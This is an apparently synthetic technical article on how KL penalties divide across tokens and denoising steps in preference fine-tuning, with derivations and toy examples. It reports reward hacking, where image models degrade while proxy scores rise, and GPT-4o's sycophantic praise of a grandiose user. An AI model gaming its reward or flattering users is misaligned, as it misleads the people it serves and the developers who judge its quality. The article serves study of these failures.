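# How the KL penalty is distributed across generation steps in preference fine-tuning, and its effect on reward hacking

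## Fine-tuning on preferences with a penalty for leaving the original model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training generative models such as chatbots and image generators, after the model has learned to imitate a large body of text or pictures. Each output the model produces receives a score, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well. Most versions of the method also penalize the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Because chatbots and image generators both build their outputs in steps, the penalty can fall more heavily on some steps than on others, either by design or as a side effect of the code.

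### Where the score comes from, and how it fails

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so developers learn one from human comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people looked at pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, then learned to give each summary a number such that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

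$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs. The predicted probability of choosing the first output is 50% when the gap is 0 and 88% when the gap is 2.

For some tasks, a program can score the output, which gives a checkable reward. For example, it can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. Some properties of images can be checked too. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) used an object detector to reward an image model for drawing the requested number of objects, and rewarded it for rendering requested text with fewer wrong characters.

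Either kind of score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people want. Over-optimization, or reward hacking, happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model also scores higher on new prompts, but the score doesn't accurately measure the true reward.

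In a well-known text example from April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet and the model answered with admiration. Preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce this behavior. In cruder cases, a model repeats rare words because the reward model happens to score them highly.

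Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro against HPS, a learned score of human aesthetic preference. The HPS score rose, but the images became over-saturated, with warped objects and duplicated limbs, and measures of how well they matched the prompt fell. To find out why HPS had not penalized these defects, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible defect. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance.

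Checkable rewards have the same problem. When Liu and colleagues trained on object counts, positions and colors with no KL penalty, accuracy on the task rose from 63% to 95%, but DeQA, an automatic image-quality score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, accuracy again reached 95% and DeQA fell only to 4.01, though training took longer. DeQA is itself a learned scorer, so it too is only a proxy for image quality.

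### The penalty and the distribution it leads to

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose a reference model answers a question with "yes" or "no", each with probability 0.5, and the fine-tuned model says "yes" with probability 0.9. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$. It would be zero if the two models agreed. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, and preference fine-tuning normally puts the fine-tuned model first. With that order, the divergence is large when the fine-tuned model often produces what the reference model almost never produces. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.64, while raising it by the same amount from 0.01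 to 0.50 gives 1.61.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty to keep a language model near its starting point. The standard objective is expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The fine-tuned model is $\pi$, the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger pull towards the reference model. Unusually for an objective in deep learning, this one has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

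$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

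The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reads a further fact off the same line: a model that misses the optimum falls short by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. (That paper writes $1/\beta$ where this convention has $\beta$, as does *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), so in both of them a larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull.)

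In the yes/no example, suppose the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Under the tilted distribution, the probability of "yes" is 73% with $\beta = 1$ and 90% with $\beta = 0.455$. The second case is the fine-tuned model above. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability is almost 100%.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* also notes that no other distribution has a higher expected reward than the tilted distribution at the same divergence. But this reward is the proxy. If the reward model overrates some output by an amount $\delta$, the odds of that output are $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ times what they would be under the correct score. For $\delta = 1$, that factor is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty limits how much the error can change the model but does not correct the error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from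 Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the model still maximizes a wrong score, only within a smaller neighborhood of the reference model, and that a better reward would be the more direct remedy.

The same paper also points to recent large-scale training of language models for reasoning that drops the penalty altogether, and Lambert reports that KL penalties have become rarer as checkable rewards have spread. A model trained with $\beta = 0$ still moves away from the original model, but the training objective doesn't penalize it for doing so.

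### Generating in steps

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

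Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

Diffusion and flow models start from an image of pure random noise and remove the noise over a series of denoising steps. Throughout, $t = 1$ is pure noise and $t = 0$ is the finished sample, so generation runs from 1 down to 0. Liu and colleagues use this convention, but *OP-GRPO* (2026), on the same kind of model, puts noise at 0 and data at 1. Early, high-noise steps (near $t = 1$) mostly determine layout and content, while late, low-noise steps determine detail.

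To train a flow model of the common type, developers mix a real image $x_0$ with a noise image $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. Many different pairs of image and noise could have produced the same $x_t$, so its best prediction is an average. Generation follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps. Many diffusion models instead predict the noise in $x_t$, which carries the same information because a predicted velocity $v$ implies the noise $x_t + (1-t)v$.

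At each denoising step, a sampler turns the model's prediction into the next, slightly cleaner state. A deterministic sampler solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting noise completely determines the final image. A random sampler solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and adds a little fresh noise at every step. Under a deterministic sampler, each model assigns all its probability to a single next state, so the KL divergence between two models' next-state distributions is infinite if the models disagree even slightly. Deterministic sampling also leaves reinforcement learning with little to explore, since the only randomness is in the starting noise. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the ODE into an SDE that leaves the overall distribution of noisy images unchanged at every $t$. Each next state is then drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose center depends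 on the model, and the KL divergence between two such Gaussians has a simple formula.

The objective and its solution carry over from text to images. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the same tilted distribution as the target for diffusion models. The divergence between finished images is hard to compute because a model can reach one image along countless denoising paths. Developers replace it with a sum of divergences, one for each denoising step, as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) describes.

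### Two ways to train

Online reinforcement learning repeatedly samples outputs from the current model, scores them and adjusts the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come from a partly written response. Steps that turn out better than predicted have a positive "advantage", and PPO makes them more likely. PPO also stops rewarding a change in a step's probability once it has moved more than a set fraction, often around 20%, from its value when the sample was drawn. This clipping restrains each update relative to the previous version of the model, so the KL penalty is still needed to keep the model close to the reference. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the extra network by sampling a group of outputs for the same prompt. It computes each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by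 the group's standard deviation, and in the usual setup applies that advantage to every step of the output. According to Lambert, PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. It starts from the tilted distribution and solves for the reward:

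$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The comparison formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on a fixed dataset of chosen responses $y_c$ and rejected responses $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

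Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $s(y)$ is the reward that its probabilities imply, omitting the term that cancels. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so standard DPO automatically applies the same $\beta$ to every token.

### The coefficient at a step and the divergence at a step

The coefficient can also vary from token to token. *Se-DPO* (2026) takes this approach and describes the problem as allocating KL budgets among tokens. The word "budget" can mislead, because a coefficient sets the penalty per unit of divergence at a token but does not determine how much the model will diverge there.

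Equal penalty coefficients can produce different divergences at different steps, as a toy case shows. Suppose a response has two tokens, the reference model picks each by a fair coin flip, and the reward is 1 if the first token is "yes" and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.455$ at both positions, the optimal model picks "yes" first 90% of the time and still picks the second token by a fair coin flip. The divergence is 0.37 at the first step and 0 at the second. Doubling the coefficient on the first token cuts the divergence there to 0.13, while doubling it on the second changes nothing.

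Suppose a different model leaves the first token at 50/50 but has drifted to 90/10 on the second. Its total divergence is also 0.37, since the total is the expected sum over steps, yet it has gained no reward. The two models would look the same in a training log that records only the total. In practice, the reward is an imperfect proxy for quality, outputs take anywhere from ten denoising steps to thousands of tokens, and some steps may offer much easier ways to raise the proxy without raising quality. If two fine-tuned models have the same total divergence from the reference but diverged at different steps, do they differ in quality, and does one hack its reward more?

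## How the total divergence divides among steps, and what a step-dependent coefficient changes

The standard objective predicts at which steps a well-trained model will diverge from the reference model, and how much proxy reward a developer gives up by setting different coefficients at different steps.

Let $s_t$ be the partial output after $t$ steps, counted in order of generation. In a language model, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens. In a diffusion model, it is the noisy image after $t$ denoising steps. One run of the model produces a path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, where $s_T$ is the finished output.

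### The chain rule

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log-ratio between two models is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{path})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{path})} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}$$

The path divergence is the average of the left-hand side over paths from the fine-tuned model. To average a term on the right, hold $s_t$ fixed and average over the next state. The result is the per-step divergence $D_t(s_t)$, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the next state. Averaging over $s_t$ as well gives the chain rule:

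$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[D_t(s_t)\big]$$

The histories $s_t$ come from the fine-tuned model, which can greatly affect how much a step contributes to the total. Suppose the reference model opens with "yes" 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 50% of the time. After "yes", the KL divergence between their second-token distributions is 0.37, and after "no" the distributions are identical. The second step then contributes 0.185 to the total. Measuring it on text from the reference model would give 0.0037, which is fifty times too small.

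In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) apply the chain rule to discrete diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. They average over the reference model's histories because those are easier to sample. For an intervention of small strength $\alpha$, the per-step divergence is of order $\alpha^2$, and using the wrong histories introduces an error of only order $\alpha^3$. The approximation is therefore reliable near the reference model, but not after heavy fine-tuning.

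For text, the path divergence equals the output divergence because the finished response contains every token. For images, many paths lead to the same image, so the path divergence is larger than the output divergence unless both models have the same distribution over the paths leading to each image. A diffusion model can accumulate path divergence without changing its distribution of finished images.

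### Solving for the best model, last step first

Suppose only the last step remains. The model has to choose a distribution for the final state that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. This is the standard objective in miniature, so the solution is the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The best attainable score is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)\mid s_{T-1}]$. That score is what the partial output $s_{T-1}$ is worth, and it serves as the reward for the step before. Repeating the argument back to the start gives the soft Bellman recursion:

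$$V_T = r, \qquad V_t(s_t) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp\big(V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})/\beta\big)\,\big|\,s_t\big]$$

$V_t$ is the value function, the best penalized reward still attainable from a partial output. With a very large $\beta$ it approaches the average reward of the reference model's continuations, and with a very small $\beta$ it approaches the highest reward among them. The optimal step is

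$$\pi^*(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-V_t(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

This rule makes a choice more likely if it raises the value and less likely if it lowers it. Multiplying the step probabilities together cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{path})\exp((r-V_0)/\beta)$, which is again the tilted distribution. Uehara and colleagues prove this result for diffusion models, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step rule for language models. The optimal model reaches each finished image by the same mix of paths as the reference model, so its path divergence equals its output divergence.

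For diffusion models, the result depends on whether the model can also adjust its distribution of starting noise. Uehara and colleagues allow this, but *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the starting noise a standard Gaussian. Each starting noise then has its own tilted distribution, and the mixture of these distributions matches the overall target only if $V_0$ is the same for every starting noise.

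The recursion also lets a developer split training at any step $m$, with $r$ as the reward for the later steps and $V_m$ for the earlier ones. Sun, Qu and colleagues do this in *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) for an image generator that draws successively finer grids of tokens. They estimate $V_m$ by completing each partial image twice and combining the two rewards with the log-average-exponential formula above.

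### A uniform coefficient gives an uneven profile

The per-step divergence at the optimum is $\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V_{t+1}\mid s_t]-V_t\big)/\beta$, which follows from taking the logarithm of the optimal step and averaging. Let $m$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $V_{t+1}$ over the reference model's next states. If $\sigma$ is small compared with $\beta$, tilting raises the average of $V_{t+1}$ to about $m+\sigma^2/\beta$, while $V_t$ is about $m+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Therefore

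$$D_t(s_t) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(V_{t+1}\mid s_t\big)}{2\beta^2}$$

Even with the same coefficient at every step, the optimal model diverges most where the next choice makes the most difference to the value. If every continuation at a step has the same value, the model doesn't diverge there.

For such a weak tilt, the value is close to the expected reward of the reference model's continuations, which *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as the linearization of the soft value. The variance at a step then measures how much that step changes the expected final reward. Averaged over histories, these variances add up to the total variance of the reward under the reference model, so the divergence profile shows how much of the reward is decided at each step. If one token in a 500-token response, the choice of method, settles whether the answer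 is correct, nearly all of the optimal divergence falls on that token. Halving $\beta$ roughly quadruples every per-step divergence but leaves each step's share of the total about the same.

These are predictions for the optimum. A real training run can stop short of it, or drift at steps that don't affect the reward.

### Two tokens and two placements

Suppose a response has two tokens, each A or B, and the reference model picks each by a separate fair coin flip. The proxy reward adds 2 if the first token is A and 0.5 if the second token is A. The reference model's expected reward is 1.25.

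With $\beta=1$ at both tokens, the optimal model picks A as the first token 88% of the time and as the second token 62% of the time. The divergences at these tokens are 0.328 and 0.030, respectively. The variance formula predicts 0.5 and 0.031, so it is accurate at the second token and too high at the first, where the tilt is strong.

With a coefficient of 4 at the first token and 0.25 at the second, the two probabilities swap, and so do the two divergences. The total divergence is still 0.358, but the expected proxy reward is 1.69 instead of 2.07.

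The result changes if the proxy is wrong about one token. Suppose that choosing A is really worth −1 either as the first token or as the second, and that the proxy is right about the other token.

| Model | Divergence at first token | Divergence at second token | Proxy reward | True reward if A first is worth −1 | True reward if A second is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
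| Coefficient 1 at both | 0.328 | 0.030 | 2.07 | −0.57 | 1.14 |
| Coefficient 4, then 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.328 | 1.69 | −0.18 | 0.36 |

Both fine-tuned models raise the proxy reward. The uniform coefficient produces reward hacking when the proxy is wrong about the first token, while the uneven schedule slightly improves the true reward in that case but produces reward hacking when the proxy is wrong about the second token. A developer therefore needs to know something about where the proxy fails to choose the better schedule.

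### What changes when the coefficient varies

Let $\beta_t(s_t)$ be a coefficient that may depend on the step and on the history so far. The objective becomes expected reward minus the expected sum of $\beta_t(s_t)\,D_t(s_t)$. The same backward argument works, with $\beta_t$ in place of $\beta$ at each step:

$$V_t = \beta_t\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp(V_{t+1}/\beta_t)\mid s_t\big], \qquad \beta_t\log\frac{\pi^*(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)} = V_{t+1}-V_t$$

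The optimum is usually no longer the tilted distribution. The log-ratio for a whole path is now the sum of $(V_{t+1}-V_t)/\beta_t$, and the intermediate values don't cancel when their denominators differ. In the two-token example, the response AB has a reward of 2 and BA has a reward of 0.5. With the uniform coefficient, the model writes AB 33% of the time and BA 7% of the time. The uneven schedule reverses these frequencies. The reference model writes both responses equally often, so a tilted distribution would always favor AB.

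A varying coefficient also makes the values harder to compute. With a uniform $\beta$, the nested averages reduce to one, $V_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)\mid s_t]$, which a developer can estimate by sampling completions from the reference model. Kang and colleagues use a discount that changes the coefficient from step to step, and they obtain only upper and lower bounds on the value. They then use the discounted reward of the predicted clean image, an approximation that both bounds share.

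The values themselves still telescope, however. Adding up the right-hand equation over all steps gives

$$r = V_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta_t(s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}$$

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derived this identity for a uniform coefficient, and *2D-DPO* (2024) extended the derivation to coefficients that vary by token. Two responses to the same prompt have the same $V_0$, so it cancels when they are compared, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in ordinary DPO. A DPO loss that multiplies each token's log-ratio by its own $\beta_t$ therefore exactly optimizes the objective with those coefficients. The same holds for denoising steps if the two paths start from the same noise.

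The identity requires the coefficient at each step to depend only on the history before that step's token. *2D-DPO* also lets it depend on the token itself. Each step then adds an extra term to the identity, equal to the token's coefficient minus the average coefficient over the optimal model's choices at that position. These terms generally differ between the chosen and rejected responses, so they don't cancel.

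This condition clarifies a difficulty in two recent methods. *Se-DPO* solves for each position separately, using only that token's own reward. This leaves a normalizing term at every position, and according to a footnote in the paper, these terms don't cancel between responses, so the loss is an approximation. If the value of what comes next is included, the normalizing terms become the $V_t$ and telescope. But the loss is still an approximation, because *Se-DPO* computes each token's weight partly from the log-ratio of the chosen token, then rescales the weights to average 1 over the finished response. Both operations use information that is available only after the token is chosen.

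In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to judge which of two responses is better, and weight each token by the attention the model pays to it while judging. They consider the exact optimum intractable without dynamic programming over tokens. The telescoping identity does that dynamic programming implicitly when the weights depend only on the history, but their weights depend on both finished responses.

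Huang and colleagues instead prove a bound on how far the true optimum can be from the ordinary DPO optimum. The bound is the product of the largest deviation of any weight from 1, the largest log-ratio at any token, and the sum of the two models' average response lengths. In their data for one Llama model, preferred responses average 269 tokens, and the heaviest token in a response typically has about 33 times the average weight. If both models' responses also average 269 tokens, the bound is roughly 17,000 times the largest log-ratio, which is too loose to guarantee much in practice.

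The two methods also interpret their weights in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues read a large weight as a strict penalty on an important token. *Se-DPO* defines a token's credit as $\beta/\beta_t$, so a large credit is supposed to loosen the penalty, but the method also multiplies the token's log-ratio by that credit. The identity supports the first reading because the factor multiplying the log-ratio is the penalty coefficient itself, and at the optimum a larger factor means a smaller log-ratio for the same change in value.

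Early in training, though, the effect can be reversed, because the weight also multiplies the gradient and so makes heavily weighted tokens move faster. Which tokens end up diverging more depends on how close training gets to the optimum. The same ambiguity applies to *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (2024), which gives early denoising steps more weight in a DPO-style loss for images.

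### Dividing a fixed budget

Zhou and colleagues treat the placement of divergence as a budget problem. They steer a discrete diffusion language model by adding a push of strength $\alpha_t$ to its internal activations at each denoising step, for example to make the text more positive. For small pushes, step $t$ shifts the desired attribute by $\alpha_t s_t$ and adds $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$ to the path divergence. (Here $s_t$ is a number, the sensitivity of the attribute to a push at that step.) The problem is to reach a given shift at the lowest cost:

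$$\min_{\alpha_t\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\sum_t c_t\alpha_t^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t\alpha_t s_t \ge E$$

At the solution, every step offers the same extra shift per unit of extra divergence, which makes $\alpha_t$ proportional to $s_t/c_t$. For the same total cost, the ratio $\rho$ between the shift from this allocation and the shift from an equal push at every step satisfies

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\big(\sum_t s_t^2/c_t\big)\big(\sum_t c_t\big)}{\big(\sum_t s_t\big)^2} = 1+\mathrm{CV}^2$$

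CV is the coefficient of variation of $s_t/c_t$, its standard deviation divided by its mean, with each step weighted by $c_t$. If $s_t/c_t$ is the same at every step, $\rho=1$ and changing the allocation gains nothing. If ten steps have the same $c_t$ and only one has any effect, the best allocation achieves about 3.2 times the shift with the same divergence, or the same shift with a tenth of the divergence.

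To test this, Zhou and colleagues used the growth of internal features associated with each attribute to estimate when that attribute takes shape. In one small model, 71% of the growth for topic came in the first eighth of the process, while sentiment emerged more gradually. According to the theorem, attributes with more concentrated growth should benefit more from an adaptive schedule. The ranking of attributes by benefit matched this prediction exactly in three of four models, with three attributes in each, and only partly in the fourth, where the attributes had similar profiles.

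At equal control over the attribute, the adaptive schedule produced better text than the equal push in 82% of comparisons. At equal text quality, it achieved stronger control in only 47%. The second comparison is closer to what the theorem describes, though measured text quality is only a stand-in for divergence.

Maximizing the total shift minus $\beta$ times the total divergence gives the optimal allocation $\alpha_t=s_t/(\beta c_t)$. A uniform penalty coefficient therefore already concentrates the change at the effective steps instead of pushing equally at every step.

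The same holds without assuming that fine-tuning makes only small changes. As with finished outputs, no model with the same path divergence as the optimum for a uniform $\beta$ has a higher expected proxy reward, because both would incur the same penalty.

For weak tilts, the framework of Zhou and colleagues also gives the price of an uneven schedule. Write $v_t$ for the variance of the value at step $t$. The schedule achieves the fraction

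$$\frac{\sum_t v_t/\beta_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t v_t}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t/\beta_t^2}}$$

of the reward gain that a uniform coefficient would achieve at the same total divergence. For the two-token schedule of 4 and 0.25, the formula gives 47%. The exact figure is 53%, a gain of 0.44 instead of 0.82.

### Reasons to use a schedule anyway

An uneven schedule therefore can't be justified as a way to get more proxy reward from the same total path budget. One possible justification is that the proxy is less reliable at some steps than at others. Huang and colleagues argue that important tokens need stricter penalties because they dominate the reward, which makes over-optimization more likely. But importance alone doesn't justify a stricter penalty, because a uniform coefficient lets the model diverge more at the tokens that affect the reward most, and that is desirable if the proxy is accurate there.

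A short calculation for weak tilts shows what should count. Suppose the proxy's value at step $t$ varies among the possible next states for two unrelated reasons: real differences in quality, with variance $u_t^2$, and errors, with variance $e_t^2$. A coefficient $\beta_t$ then gains about $u_t^2/\beta_t$ in true reward and costs $(u_t^2+e_t^2)/(2\beta_t^2)$ in divergence. Maximizing true reward minus $\beta$ times total divergence gives

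$$\beta_t = \beta\left(1+\frac{e_t^2}{u_t^2}\right)$$

A step where the errors are as large as the real differences should have twice the coefficient of a step with no errors. If the ratio of errors to real differences is the same at every step, a uniform coefficient is best even for the true reward. The errors in the two-token table are worse than this calculation assumes. The proxy scores the worse token higher, so any finite coefficient is too low at that step.

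A second justification is that the training signal may be noisy at some steps even when the proxy is accurate. Kang and colleagues estimate the value of a noisy image by predicting the clean image in one jump and scoring the prediction, which works badly at early, high-noise steps. Their discount $\gamma$ shrinks the reward signal at those steps but not the penalty, so the coefficient is highest relative to the reward at the start. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, for example, it would be about 175 times as high at the first step as at the last.

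*Se-DPO* also addresses noise, deriving token weights proportional to $|r_t|/\sigma_t^2$, where $r_t$ is the token's true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise in the model's estimate of it. For a given amount of signal, these weights minimize the noise in the comparison between two responses. In practice, a small network sets each token's weight from the size of its estimated reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. That uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured noise.

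Small errors can also accumulate over many steps. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a model should choose between *a* and *b* with equal probability at every position, but the estimated value is slightly too high after every *a*. If the overestimate makes *a* 10% more likely than *b*, a 1,000-token response will contain about 524 *a*'s on average instead of 500. Chance alone would typically move the count by only about 16. By the chain rule, the divergences from the target at each token add up, so about 0.0011 per token becomes about 1.1 over the response.

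A schedule chosen to suppress noise also changes the optimum. More data would reduce the noise, but training would still move the model toward the altered optimum. A developer can avoid this by scaling the reward and penalty terms at a step together, which changes the size of the updates without changing the coefficient relative to the reward.

Sun and colleagues use a weight of this kind. Their finest grids contain far more tokens than their coarsest, so they divide the loss at each step by a power of the number of tokens in its grid. Weighting both terms this way would not change the optimum for a model flexible enough to represent it.

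Their image generator can't represent a tilted distribution in which tokens within a grid depend on each other, because it draws all the tokens in a grid independently, given the coarser grids. Sun and colleagues state that the best such model comes as close as possible to the ideal distribution at each state, but this is exactly true only at the last step. At earlier steps, the model should also avoid states from which it can't represent the ideal continuation, even if an unrestricted model would do well there.

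Limited capacity alone is a fairly weak argument for a schedule. If training finds the best restricted model for a uniform $\beta$, no other restricted model has a higher expected proxy reward at the same path divergence, by the same proof as before. A schedule can still help when training doesn't find that model, for example because steps with many tokens dominate the updates to shared parameters. It can also reach combinations of reward and divergence that aren't optimal for any uniform $\beta$.

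A developer may also have a goal other than getting the most reward for the least path divergence. Someone who wants an image model to produce richer colors but keep its variety of layouts could set a high coefficient at the early steps and a low one at the late steps. The optimum would then differ from the tilted distribution by design, and the developer would accept less proxy reward to keep that variety.

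## The exact per-step penalty in diffusion and flow models

The output divergence between two real diffusion models can't be computed because the probability of a finished image $x_0$ is an intractable integral over every sequence of noisy images that could have led to it.

### A bound in place of the output divergence

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, an early method for training text-to-image models with reinforcement learning, argue that the penalty should ideally apply only to the final image. Since they can't compute it there, they penalize the sum of the per-step divergences, which is an upper bound:

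$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big)\;\le\;\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\big[D_t(x_t)\big]$$

If both models start from the same noise distribution, the right-hand side equals the path divergence by the chain rule. Applying the chain rule to the finished image first, and then to the path that led to it, shows that the path divergence also equals the output divergence plus the average divergence between the two models' distributions over paths to the same image. The second term can't be negative, which proves the bound.

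The path divergence can be much larger than the output divergence. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of starting noise. In the reference model, the first kind becomes a cat 90% of the time and a dog otherwise, and the second kind does the reverse. A fine-tuned model that swaps these probabilities still draws half cats and half dogs, so its output divergence is 0, but its path divergence, which determines the penalty, is $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\tfrac19\approx 1.76$.

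DPOK, too, optimizes the bound only approximately. Changing an early step changes the divergence at that step, but it also changes the noisy images passed to later steps, which affects how much those steps diverge. Fan and colleagues leave this second effect out of the gradient because it takes a lot of computation, and they report that training works well without it. Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO loss also omits the effect, because it adds each step's KL as a separate term at states that have already been sampled.

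For a fully flexible model, the omission changes the optimum. The next state is now valued at each step by the fine-tuned model's expected reward from there, without subtracting the later penalty. Suppose the first step chooses between two layouts that are equally likely under the reference model. The first always receives a reward of 0.6. The second receives 0 or 1, with equal probability under the reference model, depending on details determined in later steps. With $\beta=0.455$, the second layout has a value of 0.73 after subtracting the later penalty, and the exact optimum picks it 57% of the time. Without subtracting that penalty, its value is 0.90, and the model picks it 66% of the time. The divergence at the first step is then about five times as large.

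*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* proposes another objective that values each state by the reward the reference model would get by continuing from there. The second layout's value would then be only 0.50, and the model would pick it 45% of the time. All three versions use the same per-step KL and the same $\beta$, but they produce different divergence at the first step.

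### The KL divergence between two Gaussian steps

Fine-tuning changes the mean of a random sampler's Gaussian step but, in these methods, not its variance. Let the two models' means be $\mu$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with the same variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The log-ratio of the two densities at a point $x$ is

$$\frac{\|x-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu\|^2}{2s^2}$$

Now average over draws from the fine-tuned model. The first squared distance averages $\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2+ds^2$ and the second averages $ds^2$, so

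$$D_t=\frac{\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}$$

A shift of one standard deviation in one coordinate adds 0.5 to the divergence, and a shift of two adds 2. The divergence is summed over every coordinate of the image, so developers often use small penalty coefficients. For example, Fan and colleagues weighted the reward by 10 and the divergence by 0.01 in one set of experiments, which is equivalent to $\beta=0.001$.

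### What Flow-GRPO charges at each noise level

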